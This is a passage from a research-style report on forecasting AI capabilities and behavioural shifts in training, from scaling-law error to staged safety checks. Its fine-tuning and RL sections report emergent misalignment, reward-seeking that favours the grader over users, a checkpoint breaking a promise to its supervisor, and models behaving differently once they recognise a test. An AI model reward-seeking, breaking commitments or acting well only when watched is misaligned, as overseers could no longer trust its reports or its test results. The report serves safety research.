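| 10 times | 0.5% | 2.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 100 times | 0.9% | 4.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 times | 1.4% | 6.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 times | 1.8% | 9.2 points | 0.4 points |

A forecaster who wants to stay within 5 points can extrapolate by a factor of about e^(0.01/δα). That factor is 148 if δα is 0.002, and halving δα squares it, to about 22,000. If the formula holds over that whole range, better measurement lets forecasts reach much further. In weather models, by contrast, error grows exponentially, so halving the starting error extends the forecast by one doubling time.

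Better measurement of the exponent is also affordable. If L∞ is known and each small run has a random relative error σ in its reducible loss, the standard error of the exponent is

$$\delta\alpha \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\ln C_i - \overline{\ln C}\right)^2}}$$

If σ is 0.7%, five runs spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range of compute give a δα of 0.002. Training four models at each size would halve δα, as would spreading the five runs over a ten-thousandfold range. Real fits are less precise because the forecaster also has to estimate L∞, and a higher L∞ with a larger α can fit the small runs almost as well.

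Forecasts of when a capability will arrive are more sensitive to errors in predicted loss than forecasts of the score. Suppose the loss falls by 0.05 nats for each unit of ln C, where C is training compute, and a capability appears at a known loss. An error of 0.01 nats in the predicted loss then shifts the crossing by 0.2 units of ln C, which is about 22% more compute or 18% less. If the loss falls at the same rate within a run of fixed model size, a crossing predicted for step 100,000 could come anywhere from about step 82,000 to step 122,000. The shift grows as progress slows, so if the loss falls by 0.025 nats per unit, the same error could mean about 49% more compute.

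The second step is usually the weaker one. If the forecaster's estimate of the midpoint L₀ is off by 0.1 nats, a model that will score 50% is forecast to score 12% or 88%. When every small model scores near the floor, their scores give almost no information about where the midpoint is. In an example from Van Adrichem and colleagues, an S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models' scores on a maths competition predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

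### When the formula stops applying

All these calculations assume that one formula holds from the smallest run to the largest. If models start to learn differently somewhere in between, the forecast can fail no matter how precisely the developer has measured α.

The experiments on invented biographies, in which recall jumped at a certain model size, show how this could happen. A developer who trained only models below that size would fit a flat line to the scores. Training more small models would narrow the error bars without correcting the forecast. Some researchers use "broken" scaling laws, which allow the curve to change direction, but data from one side of a break don't show where it will be.

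Developers also cause such changes when they alter the training recipe. A law fitted to models trained only to predict text may not hold for models that then go through long reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

### How often test scores follow a simple law

Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalyzed an earlier study of 46 tasks to see how scores changed with the loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and followed a simple formula. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to tell, or improved suddenly.

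Later papers cite the study by Lourie and colleagues as evidence that most scaling laws for task performance fail to extrapolate. That slightly overstates the finding, because the study sorted tasks by the shape of their curves and didn't measure forecast errors. Performance on a task with no trend may be easy to forecast, at least until a trend appears.

They also compared ten tasks that appear in two studies, and show three with quite different results. In one study, performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down as scale increased, while in the other it followed a clean scaling law. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study, but only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss; the trend appeared over a wider range.

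The BoolQ result is a clear example of a practical limit, since training more varied models removed it. Lourie and colleagues say that downstream laws are unreliable "under current practice", and compare this to the years when neural networks were notoriously hard to train. A developer still has to show that a law holds for the task in question before relying on it, which is difficult when the small models lack the capability.

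### Newer forecasting methods

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways of getting more information out of small models or early checkpoints. Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning small models on varying amounts of data for the task. More fine-tuning makes a skill appear in smaller models, and the researchers extrapolated from that shift to models without fine-tuning. In some cases they could tell whether a skill would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute, a much smaller increase than the thousandfold ones in later forecasts.

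*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the S-shaped formula with a small neural network, NeuNeu. It learned from 144 public training runs, which covered six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicts the scores for the rest from the run's past scores and the probabilities the model being trained assigns to 256,000 separate tokens of text.

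NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve. The comparison favoured the curve, because the researchers gave it the true future loss, so only the second step could add error. NeuNeu also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned from models of at most 1 billion. When the researchers withheld 13 tasks from its training, its error on those tasks was still lower than that of curves fitted to them directly.

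About 90% of the improvement came from using the run's past scores with a flexible model. The token probabilities supplied the rest, and the average loss added nothing. The researchers conclude that the limits of existing scaling laws "are not fundamental to the prediction problem". Their results support this for average errors on multiple-choice tests, but a method can have a small average error and still miss a sudden jump on one task. NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the true scores. That figure is also an average, so it doesn't show how the ranges perform just before a jump.

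**Following an expert's solution.** A model that can't solve a problem may still assign fairly high probability to the steps of a correct solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use this to measure progress. They run an expert's written solution through the model once and record, for example, how often the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. Different weightings of ten such statistics give 80 candidate measures. To choose one for each task, they fit each candidate to the first half of the available checkpoints and keep the one that best predicts the second half.

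The method was tested on OLMo-3-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters. Checkpoints up to step 80,000 were used to forecast the model's scores on ten tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as many steps into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from compute.

The results for individual tests are more mixed. The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten. The paper describes it as comparable on the others, but it was off by 4.9 points on one science test, where the forecast based on loss was off by 0.1, and by 6.9 points on another, where the forecast based on compute had almost no error. All ten forecasts come from one run.

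The experiment also shows that a close fit is weak evidence of an accurate forecast. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, all three methods matched the early checkpoints well, but the forecast from the loss was 9 points too high.

Small models did better at the simpler job of ranking training datasets. Patel and colleagues used models with only a few million parameters to rank 25 datasets by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would score after training on each. They ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. A developer can therefore use very small models to tell which dataset is better, but the ranking doesn't show when a capability will arrive.

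**Fitting hints and size together.** Van Adrichem and colleagues use hints to lift small models off the floor, then fit one formula to all sizes and hint levels. If H is the amount of help and C is now the logarithm of compute, the score is

$$y(C,H) = \max\!\left(F,\; \ell + (a - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

where σ is the standard S-shaped function, F is the floor, and ℓ and a are the lower and upper limits of the curve. More help has the same effect as more compute, so hinted scores from small models reveal a part of the curve that the models could otherwise reach only by growing. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the ordinary test.

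Across all model families and tests, the median error for the largest model was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law. In the Delphi series, a model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%. A fit to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations came within 3 points of that score. The standard law's prediction was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the law was fitted to models trained with up to 10²² operations.

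Part of the remaining error came from variation between seeds. With one seed at each size, the Delphi forecasts had a mean error of 10.2 points. Adding more seeds and two extra sizes cut it to 3.3 points. Averaging three seeds should reduce random error by a factor of only about 1.7, so the extra sizes or luck probably helped too.

The main comparison leaves out families in which every model scored zero on the original test, because predicting zero for the next model would be trivially right. Those cases matter for safety because they are where a hinted forecast could give a false alarm. A model may improve steadily with more help but never become able to do the task alone.

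| Method | Forecast | Error | Error of standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuNeu | Last 80% of a run from its first 20% | 2.0 points on average | 3.6 |
| Proxy measures | Step 1.4 million from the first 80,000 steps | 2.4 points on average | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Hinted scaling law | Largest model in a family from smaller ones | 4.3 points (median) | 21 |

These errors aren't comparable, because the tasks and extrapolation distances differ. NeuNeu and the proxy measures also rely on early results from the run they are forecasting. The hinted law is the only method here that predicts a large model's performance from smaller models alone, so it is the only one that could help a developer before the large model's training starts.

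### What a compute budget makes possible

A safety team may care more about the best score anyone could get from a model with further training than about the model's current score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate such a ceiling in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six tests and fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pre-training compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated ceiling is 54% on a set of hard maths problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

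The researchers tested whether the curves last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many of the newer models scored above the curve on the maths problems and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions.

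Accounting for compute helped less than this may suggest. Predictions of that share were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, but a single fixed ceiling that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. The researchers also checked each curve only at levels of compute it already covered, so they tested whether it holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

The two tests with moving ceilings, maths and instruction-following, are also the ones on which models improve most after pre-training. Models that had only been pre-trained scored well below the ceiling on these tests but close to it on a broad knowledge test. When a score depends heavily on later training, a forecast based on pre-training compute goes out of date as developers find better methods.

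### Trends across the industry

Outsiders who don't know a company's training methods or compute can still extrapolate from the models it has released. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that had set a record on release. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models.

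The line's forecast for 12 November 2026 was 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. That score is just inside the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. The previous record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also above the line. On 17 November, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

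Three models above the line suggest, but don't prove, that progress has sped up again. Epoch also revises the index as new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, scores 153.99 in one Epoch dataset and 153.06 in a later one, so a November score may not be exactly comparable with a September forecast.

A change in the trend itself produces far larger forecasting errors than scatter around the trend line. Extending the older, slower line to November 2026 would have given a score of about 146. The record was 28 points higher, a gap that would have taken more than four years to close at the old rate. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged and companies turned to reinforcement learning. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI adds that the speed-up is concentrated in programming and maths, where a computer can easily check answers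 and so reward the right ones. Fitting a line to earlier models would not have revealed the change in training methods that caused the speed-up.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, doubling every 4.2 months on average. This is a little slower than the fitted 3.6-month rate, but the 27-hour figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks.

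The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons grow by that factor in about four months at the current rate, so a forecaster who knows the trend well can still be wrong by about four months on when a model will reach a given horizon.

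These trends depend on how fast researchers work, and AI now does some of that work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next (recursive self-improvement, or RSI), a straight line fitted to past releases will keep giving forecasts that are too low.

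### Which of these errors are practical

Most of the errors in this record came from practical limits, because they shrank with better methods. More seeds and sizes improved the Delphi forecasts, hints gave information about models stuck at the floor, and a wider range of losses revealed a trend on BoolQ.

Nobody has shown that there is a limit to how far such improvements can reduce forecast error, though few have looked for one. Researchers could apply the same test as in weather forecasting by adding small runs a few at a time and plotting the forecast error against the precision of the fit. If the error levelled off above zero, they could train several copies of the large model with different seeds. If the copies' results varied by as much as the remaining error, chance in the large run would have become the main obstacle. The Delphi series has only one model at its largest size, so nobody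 can tell how much of the 3-point error is due to that model's seed.

Even that floor would apply only to forecasts made from the recipe, so it would not be an intrinsic limit. Someone forecasting from small models alone knows nothing about the state of the large run. A jump that their forecast misses might still have been predictable from measurements inside the large model.

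## Sudden changes in behaviour during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A capability is something a model can do, while a tendency is something it does by default. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never do so until it is trained further. Developers shape tendencies mostly after pre-training, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller set of example answers. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks such as maths and coding, where a program can check the answer.

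Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) are harder to forecast than pre-training in some respects. They can be short, and the experiments described below run for tens or hundreds of steps, fewer than the 975 steps of warning that Howe had for the copying skill. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each RL update changes the data the model will learn from next, so the training data are not fixed in advance. A tiny difference in the weights can change one sampled word and therefore the next training example, which gives small errors another way to grow. The reward also covers only what the grader can check, so a strategy that fools the grader can earn as much reward as one that does the task.

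### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the moment of change in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful material such as bad medical advice. In their simplest version, they left the original weights alone and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a correction to one weight matrix built from two vectors:

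$$W' = W + b\,a^{\top}$$

The vector a determines which inputs trigger the correction, and b determines what it adds to the model's internal activity. During training, b changed direction abruptly while the gradient became unusually large. When the researchers amplified the adapter, harmful answers also increased sharply around that point in training.

Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch then measured the change in ordinary answers in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025). They compared the whole distribution of answers before and after each point in training, and had another language model score the answers on properties described in plain English, such as alignment and verbosity. They found that behaviour changed after the gradient peaked, so a model can change internally before its answers visibly change.

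That gap might give a developer some warning, but both studies looked for the turn already knowing that misalignment would follow. A peak in the gradient shows that the weights are under strong pressure to change. Harmless fine-tuning could also produce one, so a peak alone doesn't show that the model is becoming misaligned. The monitor for emergent misalignment mentioned earlier usually gave no advance warning.

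RL can have similar side effects. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded models for their winnings in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The models learned to betray their partners and also became more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how to divide money with a stranger. The experiment compares models before and after training, so it doesn't show when the wider change happened.

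### How a rewarded strategy spreads

RL resembles natural selection, with answers in place of organisms and reward in place of reproductive success. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation for how the probability π of one answer changes in an update:

$$\Delta\pi = \eta\,\pi f + \text{noise}$$

Here η is the learning rate, and f is the answer's growth advantage, which depends on the scores of that answer and related ones. An answer's gain is proportional to how common it already is. The noise comes from the random choice of prompts and answers in each batch.

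If a strategy's advantage over the alternatives is constant, the odds of the model using it grow exponentially. Suppose it starts in 0.01% of answers and its odds double every 50 steps. If a developer saved a checkpoint every 300 steps, starting at step 0, the strategy would appear in 0.01%, 0.6%, 29% and then 96% of answers. A test of 100 answers at the second checkpoint would miss it about half the time, and the strategy would then seem to appear suddenly at the third, even though its odds had grown at a constant rate throughout.

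How early a test catches it depends on the number of answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing the strategy at least once, a tester with n answers needs its share to be about 3/n. If s is the growth rate of the odds, the time left before the strategy reaches half of all answers is then roughly

$$t_{\text{lead}} \approx \frac{1}{s}\,\ln\frac{n}{3}$$

This has the same form as the horizon formula for exponential error growth. Each tenfold increase in the sample adds the same amount of warning, here about 166 steps.

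However, a constant advantage may be too optimistic. In the equation from *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, f itself depends on how often training samples the answers that earn the reward. If only a strategy's own samples strengthen it, a rare strategy gets very little practice, and its share p grows as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,p^2$$

where a is a constant. This is the equation for sparse parity with three relevant bits, in which nearly all the visible change comes at the end. The table compares the two cases, both starting at 0.01% and reaching 50% after 664 steps:

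| Answers tested | Share needed for a 95% chance of one sighting | Warning with a constant advantage | Warning if only its own samples help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 76 steps | Under 1 step |
| 100 | 3% | 252 steps | 2 steps |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 419 steps | 22 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 585 steps | 222 steps |

In the second case, a small sample gives practically no warning, but ten times as many answers give about ten times as much warning. Real strategies probably fall between the two cases, because reinforcing one answer also makes similar answers more likely.

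In both cases the limit is practical. Larger samples always help. A tester can sometimes do without them by writing an example of the unwanted behaviour and measuring the probability the model assigns to it, but this works only for behaviour that somebody has thought of in advance.

The smooth curves also require training to sample the strategy often enough for luck to average out. A run that samples 64 answers per step would produce a one-in-10,000 strategy about once every 156 steps, so its early growth would depend on a few samples. If the strategy were one in a million, a 600-step run would have only about a 4% chance of producing it, and training can't reward a strategy that never appears. As long as the strategy's probability stays the same, the number of steps already run without it doesn't help predict how much longer it will take to appear.

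### Traits that spread without earning the reward

A trait can become more common even if it contributes nothing to the score. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, shows why. If s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies that answer's probability, the average level of the trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, s) + \mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta s]$$

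The first term, selection, is positive whenever the trait tends to occur in answers that training favours, for whatever reason. The second term, transmission, covers any change in how strongly the same answer shows the trait.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that a separate tool had identified. The researchers trained the model on school maths problems for 20 steps and held the features fixed for any given answer, so that only selection could change their averages. They followed three features, whose initial correlations with reward were positive, negative and neutral. The initial correlation indicated which way a feature would move, but not how far or along what path. The features also levelled off early while the model's maths kept improving. A developer could therefore use early measurements to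 list the traits likely to spread, but not to predict when they will spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

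In the selection model, training in more varied environments could favour reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose such a trick starts with odds of 1 to 100 against ordinary behaviour in its environment, and reward-seeking starts with odds of 1 to 10,000. The odds of each double after every 50 steps in which it earns a reward. If all 1,000 steps of training use one environment, both double 20 times and the trick stays 100 times as common as reward-seeking. If the steps are divided evenly among ten environments, the trick doubles only twice, to odds of 1 to 25, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times, to about 100 to 1. This assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others, which is the most doubtful part of the calculation.

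The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with its own toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if training is diverse enough. The boundary beyond which it dominates is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so multiplying the diversity by a fixed factor can offset making reward-seeking ten times rarer at the start.

Van der Weij and colleagues checked Trait Selection Decomposition on several RL pipelines and on language models, so the evidence for it goes beyond a toy model. But explaining how a trait spread is easier than forecasting its spread, which also requires knowing how the trait's advantage will change as the model improves and how common the trait was to begin with. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates why the trait's initial frequency matters with rich-get-richer dynamics, in which tendencies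 that are already common before RL gain the most from it.

### Reward-seeking during one o3 run

The most direct measurements from a commercial model come from checkpoints of one RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without any safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model increasingly favoured its grader over its users and developers.

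A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore separated the two:

1. Make two copies of a checkpoint.
2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
3. Fine-tune the other copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
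4. Give both copies the same coding tasks, and measure how much more often each style appears when the grader is the one that rewards it.

The researchers refer to what the documents teach as a belief. They used three harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and also put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Including control pairs that left out the grader, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four checkpoints.

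The preference for the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pairing. The gap changed comparatively little in pairs without the grader, so the rise was not just a general increase in responsiveness to authority. The rise was nearly steady on two of the four main sets of tasks, but on the other two it was weaker and the evidence was mixed.

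A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The 87% rate was about the same as before it saw any documents. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two checkpoints.

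These results show that reward-seeking grew during the run, but not whether it grew gradually or abruptly. Four checkpoints are too few to tell a steady rise from a jump between two of them, and the honesty experiment compared only two. Averaging over 14 sets of tasks could also smooth out jumps that came at different times. This limit is practical, because more checkpoints would settle the question, but each one would require fine-tuning 36 more models.

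The visible reasoning would have been a poor warning sign. On tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, even though their sensitivity to it differed greatly in the other experiments. Earlier work on the same run had found that such reasoning increased, so the result evidently depends on the choice of test.

The method has passed a reasonable check. Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap was only 15 points for a similarly trained version of another model, Kimi K2.5, up from 2 for the original.

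But RL does not always produce this rise. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. The two models differ in size, data and amount of RL, any of which could explain the different results. The o3 result is consistent with the prediction about varied training but doesn't test it, since that would need a comparison run on less varied tasks.

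### Chance and regularity in reinforcement learning

RL adds a source of chance that pre-training lacks, because the model's answers are sampled at random. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how much this can matter when the reward doesn't favour any particular outcome. Zhong trained a small version of Qwen3.5 on moral dilemmas and questions about itself, and asked the model to choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong did 60 runs of 600 steps, 30 for each of two ways of asking. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, but each ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one group of answers turned into strings of hyphenated words, and one model rewarded itself for announcing that its answer deserved full marks.

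Zhong calls this a toy project, and the runs would diverge less with an ordinary grader. The runs also sampled different answers throughout, so they do not isolate the effect of one small disturbance, as a twin experiment would. Replaying one run with the same random numbers and one slightly altered weight would show whether its final persona could be predicted from an almost exact copy of the starting state.

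RL can be surprisingly regular when the reward pushes strongly in one direction. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven RL algorithms. A rank-1 part of the weight change, similar in form to the adapter in the misalignment experiments, accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and grew nearly linearly during training. Extending that line from early in training produced a final model up to 2.5 times faster than full training, while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

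Behaviour can change suddenly even when the weights change steadily. If a strategy's log-odds rise linearly with the weights, its odds grow exponentially, which looks sudden in small samples. But linear weight changes would allow a new kind of forecast, in which a developer could extrapolate the weights to build a later version of the model and test it for unwanted behaviour before training gets there. The results so far concern reasoning scores, and a rare tendency might depend on the small part of the weight change that a straight line doesn't capture.

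Other RL systems also learn in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent to navigate a simple grid. The agent's regret, the reward it missed compared with the best possible policy, fell in sudden steps, while the local learning coefficient rose in steps. The coefficient can therefore mark a change in the agent's policy, but it gives no advance warning if both change at the same time.

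### When the model recognises the test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. If a model can tell that it is in a test, the score may change when its behaviour outside tests hasn't. Suppose it misbehaves at a rate p when it doesn't recognise a test and at a rate r when it does. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-q)\,p + q\,r$$

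In the simplest case, the model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, so r is zero. Early in training, p is 10% and the model recognises 10% of the tests, which gives a measured rate of 9%. Later, p has risen to 40% but the model recognises 80% of the tests, so the measured rate falls to 8% even though real misbehaviour has quadrupled. The measured rate can also show a sudden improvement when real behaviour has not changed. If p stays at 30% while recognition jumps from 10% to 80%, the measured rate falls from 27% to 6%.

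More samples would only reduce the random error around m, which is itself the wrong number. A tester who knew q and r could solve the equation for p, but with q at 80%, any error in m would cause an error five times as large in p.

The bias can go in either direction, because a model may recognise a test but misjudge which behaviour it rewards. OpenAI describes models that correctly identified a test of whether they would refuse dangerous instructions, then wrongly concluded that the grader wanted them to obey. By the end of capabilities-focused RL, some models reasoned about oversight so elaborately that the researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were being tested. Reading the transcripts also misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's internal probes found signs of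 grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

The contrastive method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* avoids part of the problem. Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, and one model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the developer. Teaching the preference through fine-tuning leaves no such clue in the prompt, and comparing two copies of the model cancels any influence that shifts both equally. But the method can understate reward-seeking, because in some tasks the fine-tuned models seldom recalled what the documents had taught them. This would shrink the gap between the copies even in a strongly reward-seeking model.

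Evaluation awareness is a practical limit, because a model's weights contain the information about how it will behave outside tests. But the problem gets worse as models improve, whereas a sample large enough to catch a rare strategy today will be large enough to catch an equally rare one in a later model. A developer comparing checkpoints from one run therefore needs to measure, at each checkpoint, how well the model recognises tests. Otherwise, a change in that ability will look like a change in behaviour.

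## Setting safety checks when forecasts are limited

Developers can rarely say in advance when a model will gain a dangerous capability, so they test for it at intervals. A staged check is a safety evaluation that a model must pass before training, internal use or release goes further. Its designer must decide what triggers the check, how far training may go before the next one, and how much margin to leave below the dangerous level. Each decision depends on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down.

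### The checks developers use

Companies typically test their models during training, before deployment and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counts twelve such policies. Early policies based the interval between tests on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for testing at least once per doubling of effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, allowed a fourfold increase between tests and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. All three companies have since revised their policies.

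Anthropic's early figures were a fourfold increase in compute between tests and a sixfold safety buffer. A model that only just passes one test is therefore still covered by the buffer at the next, with a factor of 1.5 left over for errors. But a fourfold interval is long compared with the abrupt changes researchers have seen. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied acquired the copying skill within a single doubling of their training data. Within a run, compute grows in proportion to steps, so checks a fourfold interval apart could fall at steps 25,000 and 100,000, with none in between.

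OpenAI's more recent checks respond to events. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI tightened security because Astra might have reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also paused internal work that fell short of the stricter requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have worked on the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

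OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and refer possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

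In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

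Some reviews also happen on a schedule. *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. At the growth rate METR reports, time horizons more than triple in that time. The company must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities, and this requirement matters more than the schedule when progress is this fast.

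These policies leave much to developers' judgment, and a margin gives little protection if the developer can redefine it once a model gets close. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies, found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify and that companies often put off specifying details. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

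### Spacing checks around a precursor

Suppose a developer looks for a known precursor every Δ steps and needs R more steps to respond, and the capability arrives ℓ steps after the precursor. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a check, so the developer needs

$$\Delta + R \le \ell$$

Under Howe's rule, the copying skill appears at about 1.19 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 10,000 leaves about 1,900 steps. Checks every 500 steps and a response of 1,000 steps would take up to 1,500 of those, leaving a margin of about 400.

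But 1.19 is a median, and a safety plan has to work for the fastest runs. Howe's forecast interval begins at 1.11, which leaves only 1,100 steps. With the same response time, the developer would have to check every 100 steps.

| Step at which the precursor appears | Lead time at a ratio of 1.19 | Lead time at a ratio of 1.11 | Widest spacing that allows a 1,000-step response at 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
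| 1,000 | 190 | 110 | None |
| 10,000 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 9,500 | 5,500 | 4,500 |

Howe tested the ratio only on small copying models, so these figures illustrate the method and are not recommendations for a frontier run. But they show that there is almost no time to react when a capability forms early.

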